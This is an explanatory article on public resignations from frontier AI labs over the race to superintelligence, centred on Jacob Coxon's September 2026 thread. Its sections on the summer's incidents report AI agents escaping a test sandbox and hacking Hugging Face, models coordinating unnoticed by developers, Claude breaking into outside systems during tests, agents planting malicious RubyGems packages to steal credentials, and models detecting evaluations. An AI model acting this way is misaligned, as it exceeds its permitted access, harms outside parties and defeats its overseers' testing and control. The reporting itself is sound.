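# Public Resignations from Frontier AI Labs over the Race to Superintelligence

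## What is a public resignation from an AI lab, and what race do the statements mean?

In a public resignation, a researcher leaves an AI company and publishes the reasons as a criticism or a warning. Since 2023, a number of researchers have resigned this way from the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The most widely read resignation came on 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and posted a thread on X about Anthropic and its rival OpenAI. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives," he wrote.

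Coxon had worked on pretraining at the two companies for three years. Pretraining is the first stage of building a language model, in which the model picks up general abilities by learning to predict a very large body of text. To follow his sentence, a newcomer needs to know who "they" are, what a self-improving superintelligence would be, why building one would be a gamble, and why companies whose staff fear the result would race towards it.

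### What the companies are building

Frontier labs are companies that train the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. These labs are very large businesses. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and that OpenAI was reportedly aiming for more than $1 trillion.

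These companies most often name artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as their goal. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), OpenAI defines AGI as AI that can outperform humans across most economically valuable work. Some executives think the industry has already reached it. Cyprus Mail's *Ten days that changed the course of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "Welcome to the AGI era" when he announced the model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Superintelligence, which lies well beyond AGI, means an AI system much more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work.

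"Self-improving" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their own more capable successors. In its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic wrote that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement is not inevitable, but that it could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for. As evidence, it reported that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, and the typical engineer was adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, since it measures lines of code, not their quality.

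In the essay's most striking example, Anthropic's staff gave a group of Claude agents (programs that use a model to carry out a long task on their own) an open problem in AI safety, which is whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents closed 97%, with 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. However, humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Anthropic said the agents still lacked the judgement to decide what is worth working on, but that this might turn out to be one more skill that AI systems fail at for a time and then acquire.

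If they do acquire it, the speed of progress will depend mostly on computing power, while the people who are supposed to check the results will still read and think at human speed. Anthropic already expects human review to become the bottleneck once Claude writes code faster than its engineers can read it.

### Why the labs' own staff call it a gamble

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend. Senior people at the labs have written that they do not know how to do this for a superintelligence. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote the day before Coxon resigned that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Nolan reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's thread that Anthropic does not yet have a plan to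 solve alignment for superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Hubinger also put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. His colleague Samuel Marks wrote that researchers have only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior."

Testing is part of the difficulty. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google DeepMind, in a comment reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep doing so when it matters. Coxon gave one reason in an interview summarised in Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*: models now recognise when they are being tested and take that into account in their responses, so a good test result is weaker evidence than it looks.

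Executives at both companies see less conflict between capability and safety, and have argued that more powerful models also usually follow users' intentions better. They may well be right, but the worry could still be justified, because a rare failure in a more powerful system can do more damage.

OpenAI disclosed a lapse of this kind on 21 July 2026 and called it an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to Fatimah's *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026). While the company was testing some of its most advanced models in a closed environment, an agent got out, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. FBC News' *OpenAI AI agent escapes test, hacks Hugging Face platform* (2026) reported that the agent was trying to satisfy the goal of its test. Gold's *Employees at the world's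 biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) described two test models, while The National described a handful that coordinated without their developers noticing. The National added that systems at Anthropic and Meta had also recently gotten onto the internet without permission.

This was a fairly mild form of misalignment, in which a system pursued a test goal past the limits its makers had set. It is weak evidence about what a superintelligence would do, but much better evidence that a leading lab can lose track of what its own systems are doing. Coxon counted it among the "warning shots" that had made agreement between the labs more likely.

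### The race

Race dynamics are the pressure on each lab to move faster or take more risks because it expects its rivals to do so. Coxon said Anthropic's staff "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Marks, who still worked at Anthropic at the time, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and the fear of "less responsible" competitors. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, described the industry's history as a chain in which people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. That is a caricature, but Anthropic's founders did all work at OpenAI first.

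Every lab can make this argument at the same time, but at most one can be right that it is the most careful. The argument is also very hard to refute from inside a company, because nobody there can observe what a rival would have done with the lead.

There is some evidence that competitive pressure changes what labs do. Anthropic, the lab with the strongest reputation for caution, overhauled its safety policy, leaving it much less constrained by its own rules. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said at the time that stopping training while competitors pressed ahead "wouldn't actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic called the change a pragmatic response to a new political and competitive landscape and denied that it had given in to the market. But the new policy commits it to matching its rivals' safety efforts, so its own standard depends on what they do.

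Labs can slow down on their own for a while. After the summer's incidents, both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated. But Nolan reported that on the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI told reporters it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

The same logic applies between countries. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Donald Trump told reporters that September, adding that the contest was between China and the United States. Anthropic wrote in its June essay, quoted in a Council on Foreign Relations analysis, that slowing the technology down "would likely be a good thing" if anyone could do it effectively, but the company saw a difficulty in doing so. Whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead, so a pause needs a way to check that everyone has stopped, and "training runs are far easier to conceal than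 missile silos", as the company was quoted in the Greek newspaper To Vima.

Coxon accepts most of this picture but disagrees with his former colleagues about what to do. He called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble" and put his hopes in pacing agreements, which are commitments among labs or government rules that limit how fast AI capabilities advance. He thought these had become realistic among American labs. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he said might require a temporary ban on improving model capabilities.

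### The staff letter of July 2026

Hundreds of employees who stayed at the frontier labs had already made a similar request. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI's disclosure, they published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that this could outpace anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They also wrote that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

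Press reports give between 1,000 and more than 1,300 signatories, because the list kept growing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved by a GitHub user on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. That total includes 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. The count on the letter's own website later reached 1,171. Mowshowitz gave 1,224 the day after publication, and *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) gave 1,324 on 2 August. Mowshowitz also quoted a rough calculation, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that about 10% of employees at Anthropic, 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google DeepMind had signed by the first evening.

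The signatories were a small minority of the workforce but included a lot of the top management, so the statement was not a staff revolt. Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei signed, as did Kaplan and Pachocki. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman said his company had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

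A signature also does not commit anyone to a view about extinction, a word the drafters left out. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that argues superintelligence would probably kill everyone, complained that the statement was "softpedaling". Mowshowitz defended the vagueness as deliberate. It let people sign who wanted the option of slowing down but agreed on little else.

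### Four acts that news reports mix up

In a public resignation, a person leaves by choice and publishes the reasons as a criticism or warning. Researchers often move between labs, and some leave to found competitors, as Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati did when they left OpenAI. Safety may well have been a factor in those moves, but without a published criticism or warning they are not public resignations.

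Whistleblowing means disclosing non-public information about wrongdoing or danger to an authority or the public. Whistleblowing and resigning can each happen without the other. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called Coxon a whistleblower in its headline. So did Free Press Journal, though it also reported that he had not personally witnessed Anthropic compromising on safety to stay ahead of rivals. His thread contains no document and no new incident. The closest it comes to a disclosure is his claim that executives and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. That is inside knowledge of a kind, but it concerns what people believe, and the thread is mainly an argument.

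Serving staff who sign an open letter keep their jobs and rely on the number of signatures for influence. Signing demands much more of them in some cases than in others. *Pacing the Frontier* was a request to the government that the employers supported. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees were more confrontational in "We Will Not Be Divided", which urged their own companies to refuse Pentagon demands to use their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight, as Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported.

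A dismissed researcher may publish the same warnings as one who resigned, and those warnings may be just as sound. But the researcher did not choose to leave, so losing the job cannot count as a sign of conviction, and the researcher and the employer will often give different reasons for the dismissal.

One person can do several of these things in turn. The list of signatories that akrolsmir saved on 28 July includes Coxon, with Anthropic as his employer, and Hubinger. Six weeks later Coxon resigned. Hubinger stayed, though he wrote that Coxon was right about the danger.

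## Who left before September 2026, and what did they say?

Geoffrey Hinton was the first prominent researcher to leave one of these companies to warn the public about AI. He had done much of the early work on neural networks, the technique behind today's models, and in May 2023, aged 75, he announced that he had left Google. DW reported that he left to talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google". He denied the suggestion in some coverage that he wanted to attack the company, which he said had "acted very responsibly". The Christian Science Monitor described his departure as a retirement and quoted what he had told MIT Technology Review about discussing AI safety freely: "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that."

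Hinton warned that AI systems might soon be more intelligent than people, that "bad actors" could use chatbots to manipulate elections or incite violence, and that the rivalry between Google and Microsoft could grow into a global race. He did not accuse Google of breaking a promise or hiding an incident, so outsiders had no specific claim about the company's conduct to check.

### OpenAI in 2024

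The people who left OpenAI the following year did criticise their employer. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined in 2022, quit in April 2024. In an online profile, he gives his reason as "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He could say so openly because he had refused to sign OpenAI's exit terms. In June he helped organise an open letter about AI risk. In a statement quoted by the New York Post (2024), he said companies were "racing to develop and deploy ever more powerful artificial intelligence". He put the chance that advanced AI will destroy or severely harm humanity at 70%.

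In an August 2024 interview for *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024), Kokotajlo said that employees met a "chilling effect" when they tried to publish research on the risks, and that the communications and lobbying teams had increasing influence over what staff could publish. He already had doubts before OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and then took him back in November 2023. But three directors who cared about AGI safety lost their seats in that episode, which "sort of sealed the deal" for him. He admitted that he had no access to what was going on behind the scenes.

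William Saunders, a safety researcher at OpenAI, resigned in February 2024 and at first declined to say why. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?* reports that he later likened the company to the Titanic. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy at OpenAI, gave notice in May and, in NDTV's paraphrase, called on the labs to slow down and give safety processes the same weight as products.

Hours after Krueger left, the two heads of OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was supposed to find ways of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, began to leave too. Ilya Sutskever, also a co-founder and the chief scientist, went first. In his farewell post he said he was confident that the company's AGI would be "both safe and beneficial", as Fortune (2024) reported. In an earlier story, Fortune (2024) took his statement to mean that he was leaving for his own project, not over safety. Many people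 suspected there was more to it, because he had reportedly been a driving force behind the board's attempt to remove Altman, but he published no criticism of OpenAI when he left.

Jan Leike left OpenAI, writing that he had disagreed with the leadership about priorities until they "reached a breaking point", and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He also wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and at times had to fight for computing power. The Decoder compared this with OpenAI's earlier promise to devote 20% of its computing power to the team's problem, and concluded that the company had apparently not kept it. The claim about computing power was the most checkable one anyone made that spring, although only OpenAI had the records that could settle it. The company dissolved the team after he left.

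Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years there, most recently advising its executives and board on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. He gave three reasons in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*: OpenAI's review of what staff publish had become too restrictive for him, he wanted to be less biased and to be seen as less biased, and he had already told the executives most of what he thought they needed to do.

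Brundage wrote that "neither OpenAI nor any other frontier lab is ready", and that the world isn't ready either. He added that he did not think OpenAI's leaders would find this controversial, and that whether they would be ready in time was a different question. He thought some limits on publishing were reasonable, and he still advised most people who had the chance to work at OpenAI to do so. He also wrote that a race tempts companies to cut corners, which he described as a subject to work on after leaving but did not give as a reason to go.

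Fortune (2024) covered his exit in the same story as that of Suchir Balaji, who had left OpenAI in August after nearly four years. Balaji complained that the company had broken copyright law by training its models on other people's work.

Steven Adler also left in late 2024, after four years at OpenAI, where he led safety work on product launches and longer-term systems. He did not announce his departure until 27 January 2025. "An AGI race is a very risky gamble, with huge downside," he wrote on X, in a post that *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) quoted at length. He called the situation "a really bad equilibrium", meaning one that nobody can improve by changing course alone. Even if a lab sincerely wants to develop AGI responsibly, he wrote, others can cut corners to catch up, "and this pushes all to speed up." He asked the labs to be candid about what regulation would stop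 this, and he did not single out OpenAI for blame.

Adler's claim was general, but it fit that day's news. The Chinese company DeepSeek had built a model that seemed to match the leading American ones at a fraction of the cost. Altman said it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that OpenAI would bring forward some releases.

### The departures of 2026

Two researchers resigned within days of each other in February 2026, and their statements were very different. Mrinank Sharma ran the safeguards research team at Anthropic, though Anthropic told CNN (2026) that he was neither its head of safety nor in charge of its wider safeguards. "The world is in peril," he wrote in a two-page letter with footnotes, from "a whole series of interconnected crises" of which AI was only one. He said he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, in himself, in the organisation and in society.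 He hoped to take a poetry degree. Gizmodo's *Anthropic AI Safety Researcher Has Held the Situation, Listened* mocked the letter's vagueness, with some justice, since the letter contains no decision, incident or rule that anyone could check.

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years at OpenAI, announced her resignation in a New York Times essay about advertising in ChatGPT. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts because they believed it had no ulterior motive. She called the result an "archive of human candor", according to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*. OpenAI had said that it would label the advertisements and that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Hitzig objected that the company was building "an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules", Tech Brew's *One exit after another*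 reported. Because the rules are public, readers can test this claim over time by checking whether OpenAI loosens them.

The next group of resignations was about military work. In March 2026 Caitlin Kalinowski, who worked on robotics and hardware at OpenAI, resigned on "principle" after the company agreed to make its models available on secure Defense Department systems, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal* (2026). She objected mainly that OpenAI had not deliberated enough about surveillance and autonomous weapons before making the agreement, according to HuffPost Greece's *Ο 27χρονος Τζέικομπ Κόξον που εγκατέλειψε την Anthropic πετώντας «βόμβες»*. OpenAI replied that the agreement ruled out the uses she was worried about.

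Google signed its own Pentagon deal in April, and Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026) reported that several employees publicly said they had resigned over it. One was René Mayrhofer, a director of security for Android, who told colleagues that leaving had become "unavoidable". In his letter, which appears in TechRadar's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass*, he objected to the classified use of Google's AI models, though he did not work in AI research.

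Alex Turner, a research scientist who worked on alignment at Google DeepMind, left on 9 June 2026. His account is the most detailed of any in this period. In *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, he described writing a 25-page proposal with contract language and oversight mechanisms, and sending it to Demis Hassabis, then Google DeepMind's chief executive. Hassabis passed it to senior policy staff, who never got back to Turner. Turner learned from a group chat at 11:45 one night that Google had signed the deal.

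Turner accused the company of breaking its word, and he gave the dates. In 2018 Hassabis and Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean pledged not to support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. In February 2025 Google removed the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, and Hassabis then said that "nothing's changed about our principles." Readers can compare those statements, but other parts of Turner's account are weaker. The deal is classified, so he relied on reports that its terms were looser than OpenAI's. He was also guessing when he wrote that Dean had never threatened to resign.

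Two more people left that summer. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's "chief futurist", had led a team of seven that promoted the company's mission until OpenAI disbanded the team, as Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in February. He left in July after nearly nine years, without a warning about the race, and reportedly told staff that no single incident was behind his departure, according to AInauten's *OpenAI’s Chief Futurist Is Leaving the Company* (2026). Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team at the end of August and said nothing publicly until 11 September, three days after Coxon's thread. *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting* (Rai, 2026) reports that he then wrote that companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human while "underinvesting in safety". He was particularly worried about secrecy, arguing that a company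 could lose control of its systems without the public ever finding out.

The table gives the main reason each person stated. A dash means that reports of the departure gave no next job.

| Who | Left | Main stated reason | What an outsider could check | Next job | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, Google | May 2023 | To speak freely about AI's dangers | Nothing about Google | Retired | The Christian Science Monitor |
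| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI | April 2024 | Lost confidence in the company | Limits on publishing risk research | AI Futures Project | Kokotajlo |
| Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI | May 2024 | A personal project | Nothing | His own AI company | Fortune |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI | May 2024 | Safety losing out to products | Computing power for his team | Anthropic | HuffPost Greece |
| Miles Brundage, OpenAI | October 2024 | Independence and freedom to publish | Limits on publishing | Non-profit policy work | Brundage |
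| Steven Adler, OpenAI | Late 2024, announced January 2025 | The race itself | Whether labs speed up when rivals do | – | Nolan |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | February 2026 | Pressure to set values aside | Nothing | Poetry degree | Gizmodo |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | February 2026 | Advertising in ChatGPT | Whether OpenAI keeps its advertising rules | – | Tech Brew |
| Caitlin Kalinowski, OpenAI | March 2026 | Pentagon deal | The deal's terms, if published | – | Michigan Public |
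| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | June 2026 | Pentagon deal | The 2018 pledge and later changes | None; unemployed | Turner |
| Joe Benton, Anthropic | August 2026, announced September | The race, hidden from the public | What labs disclose about incidents | METR, which evaluates AI risks | Rai |

### What they objected to

Adler is the only person in the table who, by the end of August 2026, had both left and said that the race between labs was the main problem. Kokotajlo comes close. He talked about racing, but he left because he believed OpenAI in particular would not behave well. Benton objected to the race, but he published his reasons after Coxon did. Very few earlier resignations were over the race to superintelligence, though Coxon's thread may have looked to newcomers like the latest of many.

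Leike's complaint was narrower than Adler's. A company could in principle fix it by giving its safety researchers more computing power and influence, even if its competitors did nothing. Adler argued that a company acting alone can't fix the problem, because its rivals would take advantage. Changing labs, as Leike did when he went to Anthropic to do safety research, makes sense if he is right but helps much less if Adler is right.

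Hitzig, Kalinowski and Turner objected to things their companies were already doing or had agreed to do, so their arguments do not depend on whether superintelligence is possible. Someone who thinks AI killing everyone is science fiction could still agree that a chatbot people tell about their medical problems is a bad place for advertisements, or that Google broke its pledge on weapons. Hinton and Brundage wanted the freedom to speak and publish, which is a reason to leave even a company that behaves well.

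Several of these people shared another complaint, that the company would not keep its commitments under pressure. Leike's team had to fight for computing power after a public promise of it, Hitzig expected OpenAI to override its own advertising rules, and Turner listed the promises he thought Google had broken. Even Sharma's vague letter was about values giving way to pressure. The eight former lab employees whom New York Magazine interviewed in October 2026 had similarly mixed reasons, including loss of control, military work, and a belief that research on unemployment is better done outside a company. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on those interviews, argued that the eight already knew AI was risky when they joined, but later lost trust in the companies and their leaders. Loss of trust seems to describe the group better than "safety", although it does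 not fit Hinton, who praised Google, or Adler, who thought that even a trustworthy lab would have to speed up.

### How press lists merge them

Journalists often present these departures as a single trend, though the circumstances varied. In February 2026 CNN described Sharma and Hitzig as part of a wave of staff "loudly ringing the alarm bell". The article also covered Hinton, two co-founders who had just left xAI for reasons CNN said were unclear, and Ryan Beiermeister, an OpenAI safety executive whom the company had fired. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". She had also opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, but OpenAI denied that this was why it fired her.

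Tech Brew wrote that week that the reasons varied, but that the common thread was people responsible for AI safety leaving over ethical concerns. This was true of Sharma, but not obviously of Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, the xAI co-founders in the same article, who had posted friendly farewells and had not been in charge of safety.

Sutskever's statement expressed confidence in OpenAI, but later coverage added a motive for his exit. By September 2026 NDTV was reporting that he had stepped down over "core disagreements about how safety research was being handled". He may have had such disagreements. Rai cautioned against describing his exit as a resignation solely over safety. NDTV's list also included Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, whom OpenAI had fired over alleged leaks.

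Some accounts of these resignations are wrong. The newsletter Memorandum reported that Andrea Vallone, who studied how ChatGPT responds to users in mental distress, had left Anthropic. She had actually left OpenAI and joined Anthropic. After Coxon resigned, Axios wrote that other researchers, "particularly from Google", had resigned over safety, but the Google resignations that made news that year were over a military contract.

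The phrase "safety researcher resigns" probably causes part of the confusion, because it can describe either the person's job or their reason for leaving. Turner, for example, was an alignment researcher who resigned over weapons. HuffPost Greece handled this better than most, telling readers at the start that the ten people on its list were not one group with a common demand. The list included Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who left Google in 2020 and 2021 after disputes over research into the harms of language models.

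Merging the cases makes opposition to the race look more common than the statements support. It is also unfair to people like Hitzig, because readers who reject predictions of extinction may dismiss her argument too.

### The people who said nothing

Most people who leave a lab do not publish a warning. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer (the design behind today's language models), left Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) treated his move as part of a competition for talent, which it appears to be. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) counted two co-founders and at least six other researchers among those leaving xAI in February 2026, all within a few weeks. Such counts rely on what people post, so they miss anyone who leaves without announcing it.

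No lab publishes how many of its safety staff leave each year, or why. The closest figure is an estimate Kokotajlo gave Goldman in August 2024. He said OpenAI had employed about 30 people on AGI safety and only about 16 were left, so about 14 had gone within months. Goldman named eight of them, including the co-founder John Schulman, but quoted no public warning from them. Even if Kokotajlo, Leike, Saunders and Krueger were all among the 14, public critics would be less than a third of the total.

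This estimate is limited because it came from a critic who had already left, and it covers only one type of work at one company in one unusual year. Kokotajlo suspected that most of the others shared his view that OpenAI was not ready for AGI, but he could not speak for all of them. He described "people sort of individually giving up". Some may have left for better offers or a rest, and others may have been as worried as Leike but kept quiet for legal or financial reasons.

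Calculating the rate of protest resignations would require knowing how many people left, how many stayed, and the reasons of both groups. Seven of the eleven people in the table worked at OpenAI. This may be because OpenAI drives away a larger share of its staff than its rivals do, or because journalists watch it more closely. There were also more public resignations in 2026 than in 2023, but the labs had many more employees by then. Brundage remarked in 2024 that OpenAI had grown a lot during his six years there. The number of protest resignations would have risen even if the share of employees resigning in protest had stayed the same.

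Public attention is a poor guide to how many people resigned over the race to superintelligence. Fortune (2026) put Leike's post at 6.1 million views and Sharma's at roughly 1 million in two days, but a less prominent employee with the same complaint might have reached only a few hundred people. Overcounting is also possible. Manthorpe (2026), in *Do the latest AI resignations actually mean the world is in 'peril'?*, noted that people often take even a quiet departure as a signal of some kind.

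Some people who leave quietly speak out later. Saunders at first declined to explain why he left but became a public critic within months, and Adler waited until the new year to speak publicly. Until 11 September 2026, Benton seemed to have simply changed jobs.

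## What happened when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, and why did his warning spread?

Coxon was almost unknown outside the labs when he resigned. He was 27, British, and the son of a professor of medieval German literature. Mint reported that he won a silver medal for the UK at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2016 and a bronze the next year, studied mathematics at Cambridge, and worked in commodities before joining OpenAI in 2023. Will DePue, who worked with him there, called him a "normal researcher".

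Coxon moved to Anthropic because he thought it was more open about safety. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, he took his worries to his managers and considered switching to a safety role, but decided against it. "Even working on safety at Anthropic felt like being complicit in the race," he said. Before he quit, he met Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI in 2024, and Kokotajlo told him he was right to go.

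Some critics thought a pretraining researcher wasn't qualified to talk about extinction. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, said it was like asking an air-conditioning technician about climate change, according to *Jetzt kennt ihn jeder*, a profile in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung. The criticism is partly fair, because pretraining is not the study of whether models share human goals. But much of what Coxon wrote was about how fast the models were improving and what his colleagues believed, and he was in a good position to know about both.

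### Two facts that reports disagree on

Coxon posted on Tuesday 8 September 2026. *Follow the Power*, a partisan newsletter from Amuse on X, timed the first post at 8:04 p.m. Eastern, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reported "late Tuesday". Kleine Zeitung correctly dated it to 9 September "our time", since it was already after 2 a.m. in Vienna. Nolan mistakenly wrote that it was Monday.

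Accounts of when Coxon joined Anthropic differ, but May is much better supported than July. He told Axios that he had been there for four months, and Kleine Zeitung, citing the Washington Post, reports that he started in May. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post by paddo (2026), repeats a Daily Caller report that he joined in July and adds that some critics put his stay at six weeks. But its heading for that item gives four months, which points to May. If the critics were right, Coxon would have started on 28 July, the same day his name appeared on the staff letter with Anthropic as his employer.

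Coxon's own wording caused some confusion in the other direction. He wrote that he had spent three years "at both OpenAI and Anthropic", which a hurried reader could take to mean three years at each. He spent nearly all of that time at OpenAI and had only one summer to form an opinion of Anthropic.

### The seven posts

Coxon opened the thread by announcing his resignation and accusing both companies of failing to act responsibly. He then warned that AI systems would soon be able to hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. Most newspapers quoted a sentence from his third post, where he said that AI's own developers sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade is out. He added that this was not a marketing stunt.

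In the fourth post he tried to explain why people who believe this go on building it. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not really taken in what was at stake for civilisation, a charge that Chivers (2026) also highlighted in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*. People at Anthropic, he wrote, understood the stakes well but were trying to build it first because they trusted nobody else to be responsible.

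The fifth post was about who gets to decide. Coxon wrote that a private company's Slack, the office chat software, was the wrong place from which to launch the "endgame". He was referring to Anthropic, where, he told the Wall Street Journal in an interview reprinted by To Vima, staff discussed their models' most powerful abilities in a Slack channel. He found it "kind of insane" that this happened on engineers' laptops in San Francisco and not in a desert bunker, as with the Manhattan Project. He also wrote that anyone trying to rush alignment should first be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists, according to the full translation in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ, *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*.

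After a post on pacing agreements, Coxon ended by addressing researchers at the labs. He asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He urged them to use the moment to demand different conditions rather than keep their heads down because it was "happening anyway".

According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon's complaint was that the labs' safety work could not withstand the pressure around it, not that the work was a sham.

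### The replies from inside Anthropic

Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, replied at 9:27 p.m., 83 minutes after the first post. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) printed his reply in full. He began, "Jacob is correct here", then estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within the next decade and conceded that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. He thought the company was trying its best.

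Samuel Marks leads Anthropic's work on scalable oversight, finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check. He wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added, "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

Readers who distrusted Coxon could dismiss his thread as gossip because it described what other people believed. These replies were harder to dismiss because Hubinger was describing his own belief, under his own name, while still working for the company.

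Hubinger did not quite confirm Coxon's date. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade", which is a little over three years away if he meant the end of 2029, while Hubinger's decade runs to 2036. Hubinger's 10% is one expert's estimate, not a measurement, as paddo noted, and nobody has a method for checking it. Some reporters then confused the two men. The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* gave Hubinger's figure as Coxon's own reason for quitting.

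Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three outlets, according to paddo. Two members of OpenAI's safety staff wrote in a personal capacity that they also thought the labs should slow down.

### The rest of the week

The subject stayed in the news partly because more hacking incidents came to light. On Wednesday 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in which a Claude model had broken into a real outside system during a security test. Rai reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had done this in January, and that Anthropic had widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. On Friday researchers disclosed that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a public software library, in May. The agents had uploaded hundreds of malicious packages and tried to steal users' credentials.

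Joe Benton published *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) that same Friday. He had left about two weeks earlier, before Coxon resigned. He had planned to explain his decision at some point, but wrote that Coxon's resignation "made me want to say more now".

Benton's argument was more practical than Coxon's. He thought that holding AI progress at its present pace could count as a win, when the companies want to go much faster. He expected the technical problems to be solvable and named two obstacles, a lack of political will and the risk that companies agreeing to restrain themselves would break antitrust law. He asked for stricter reporting of accidents and near-misses, and for outside checks on the labs' safety rules. He also thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as bad as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. Hubinger had been his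 manager, and Benton vouched for the 10% figure, writing that Hubinger had worked on these problems for almost a decade, since before there was money in language models.

Josh Engels, formerly of Google DeepMind's AGI safety team, followed with a post dated 12 September. He had left three weeks earlier and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI. He wrote that there was "a terrifying chance" of AI causing immense harm within five years, though he did not know the exact probability. "There are no adults in the room," he told NBC News. Like Benton, he went to the AI evaluator METR.

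By their own accounts, Benton and Engels had both left in August, before Coxon, although Mint's report that they had announced their resignations by Thursday makes it look as if they followed him. Coxon's thread probably affected when Benton spoke, but it cannot have made either of them leave. The three left within about three weeks of each other, Engels first and Coxon last, and there is no sign that any of them prompted the others.

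### What Coxon said afterwards

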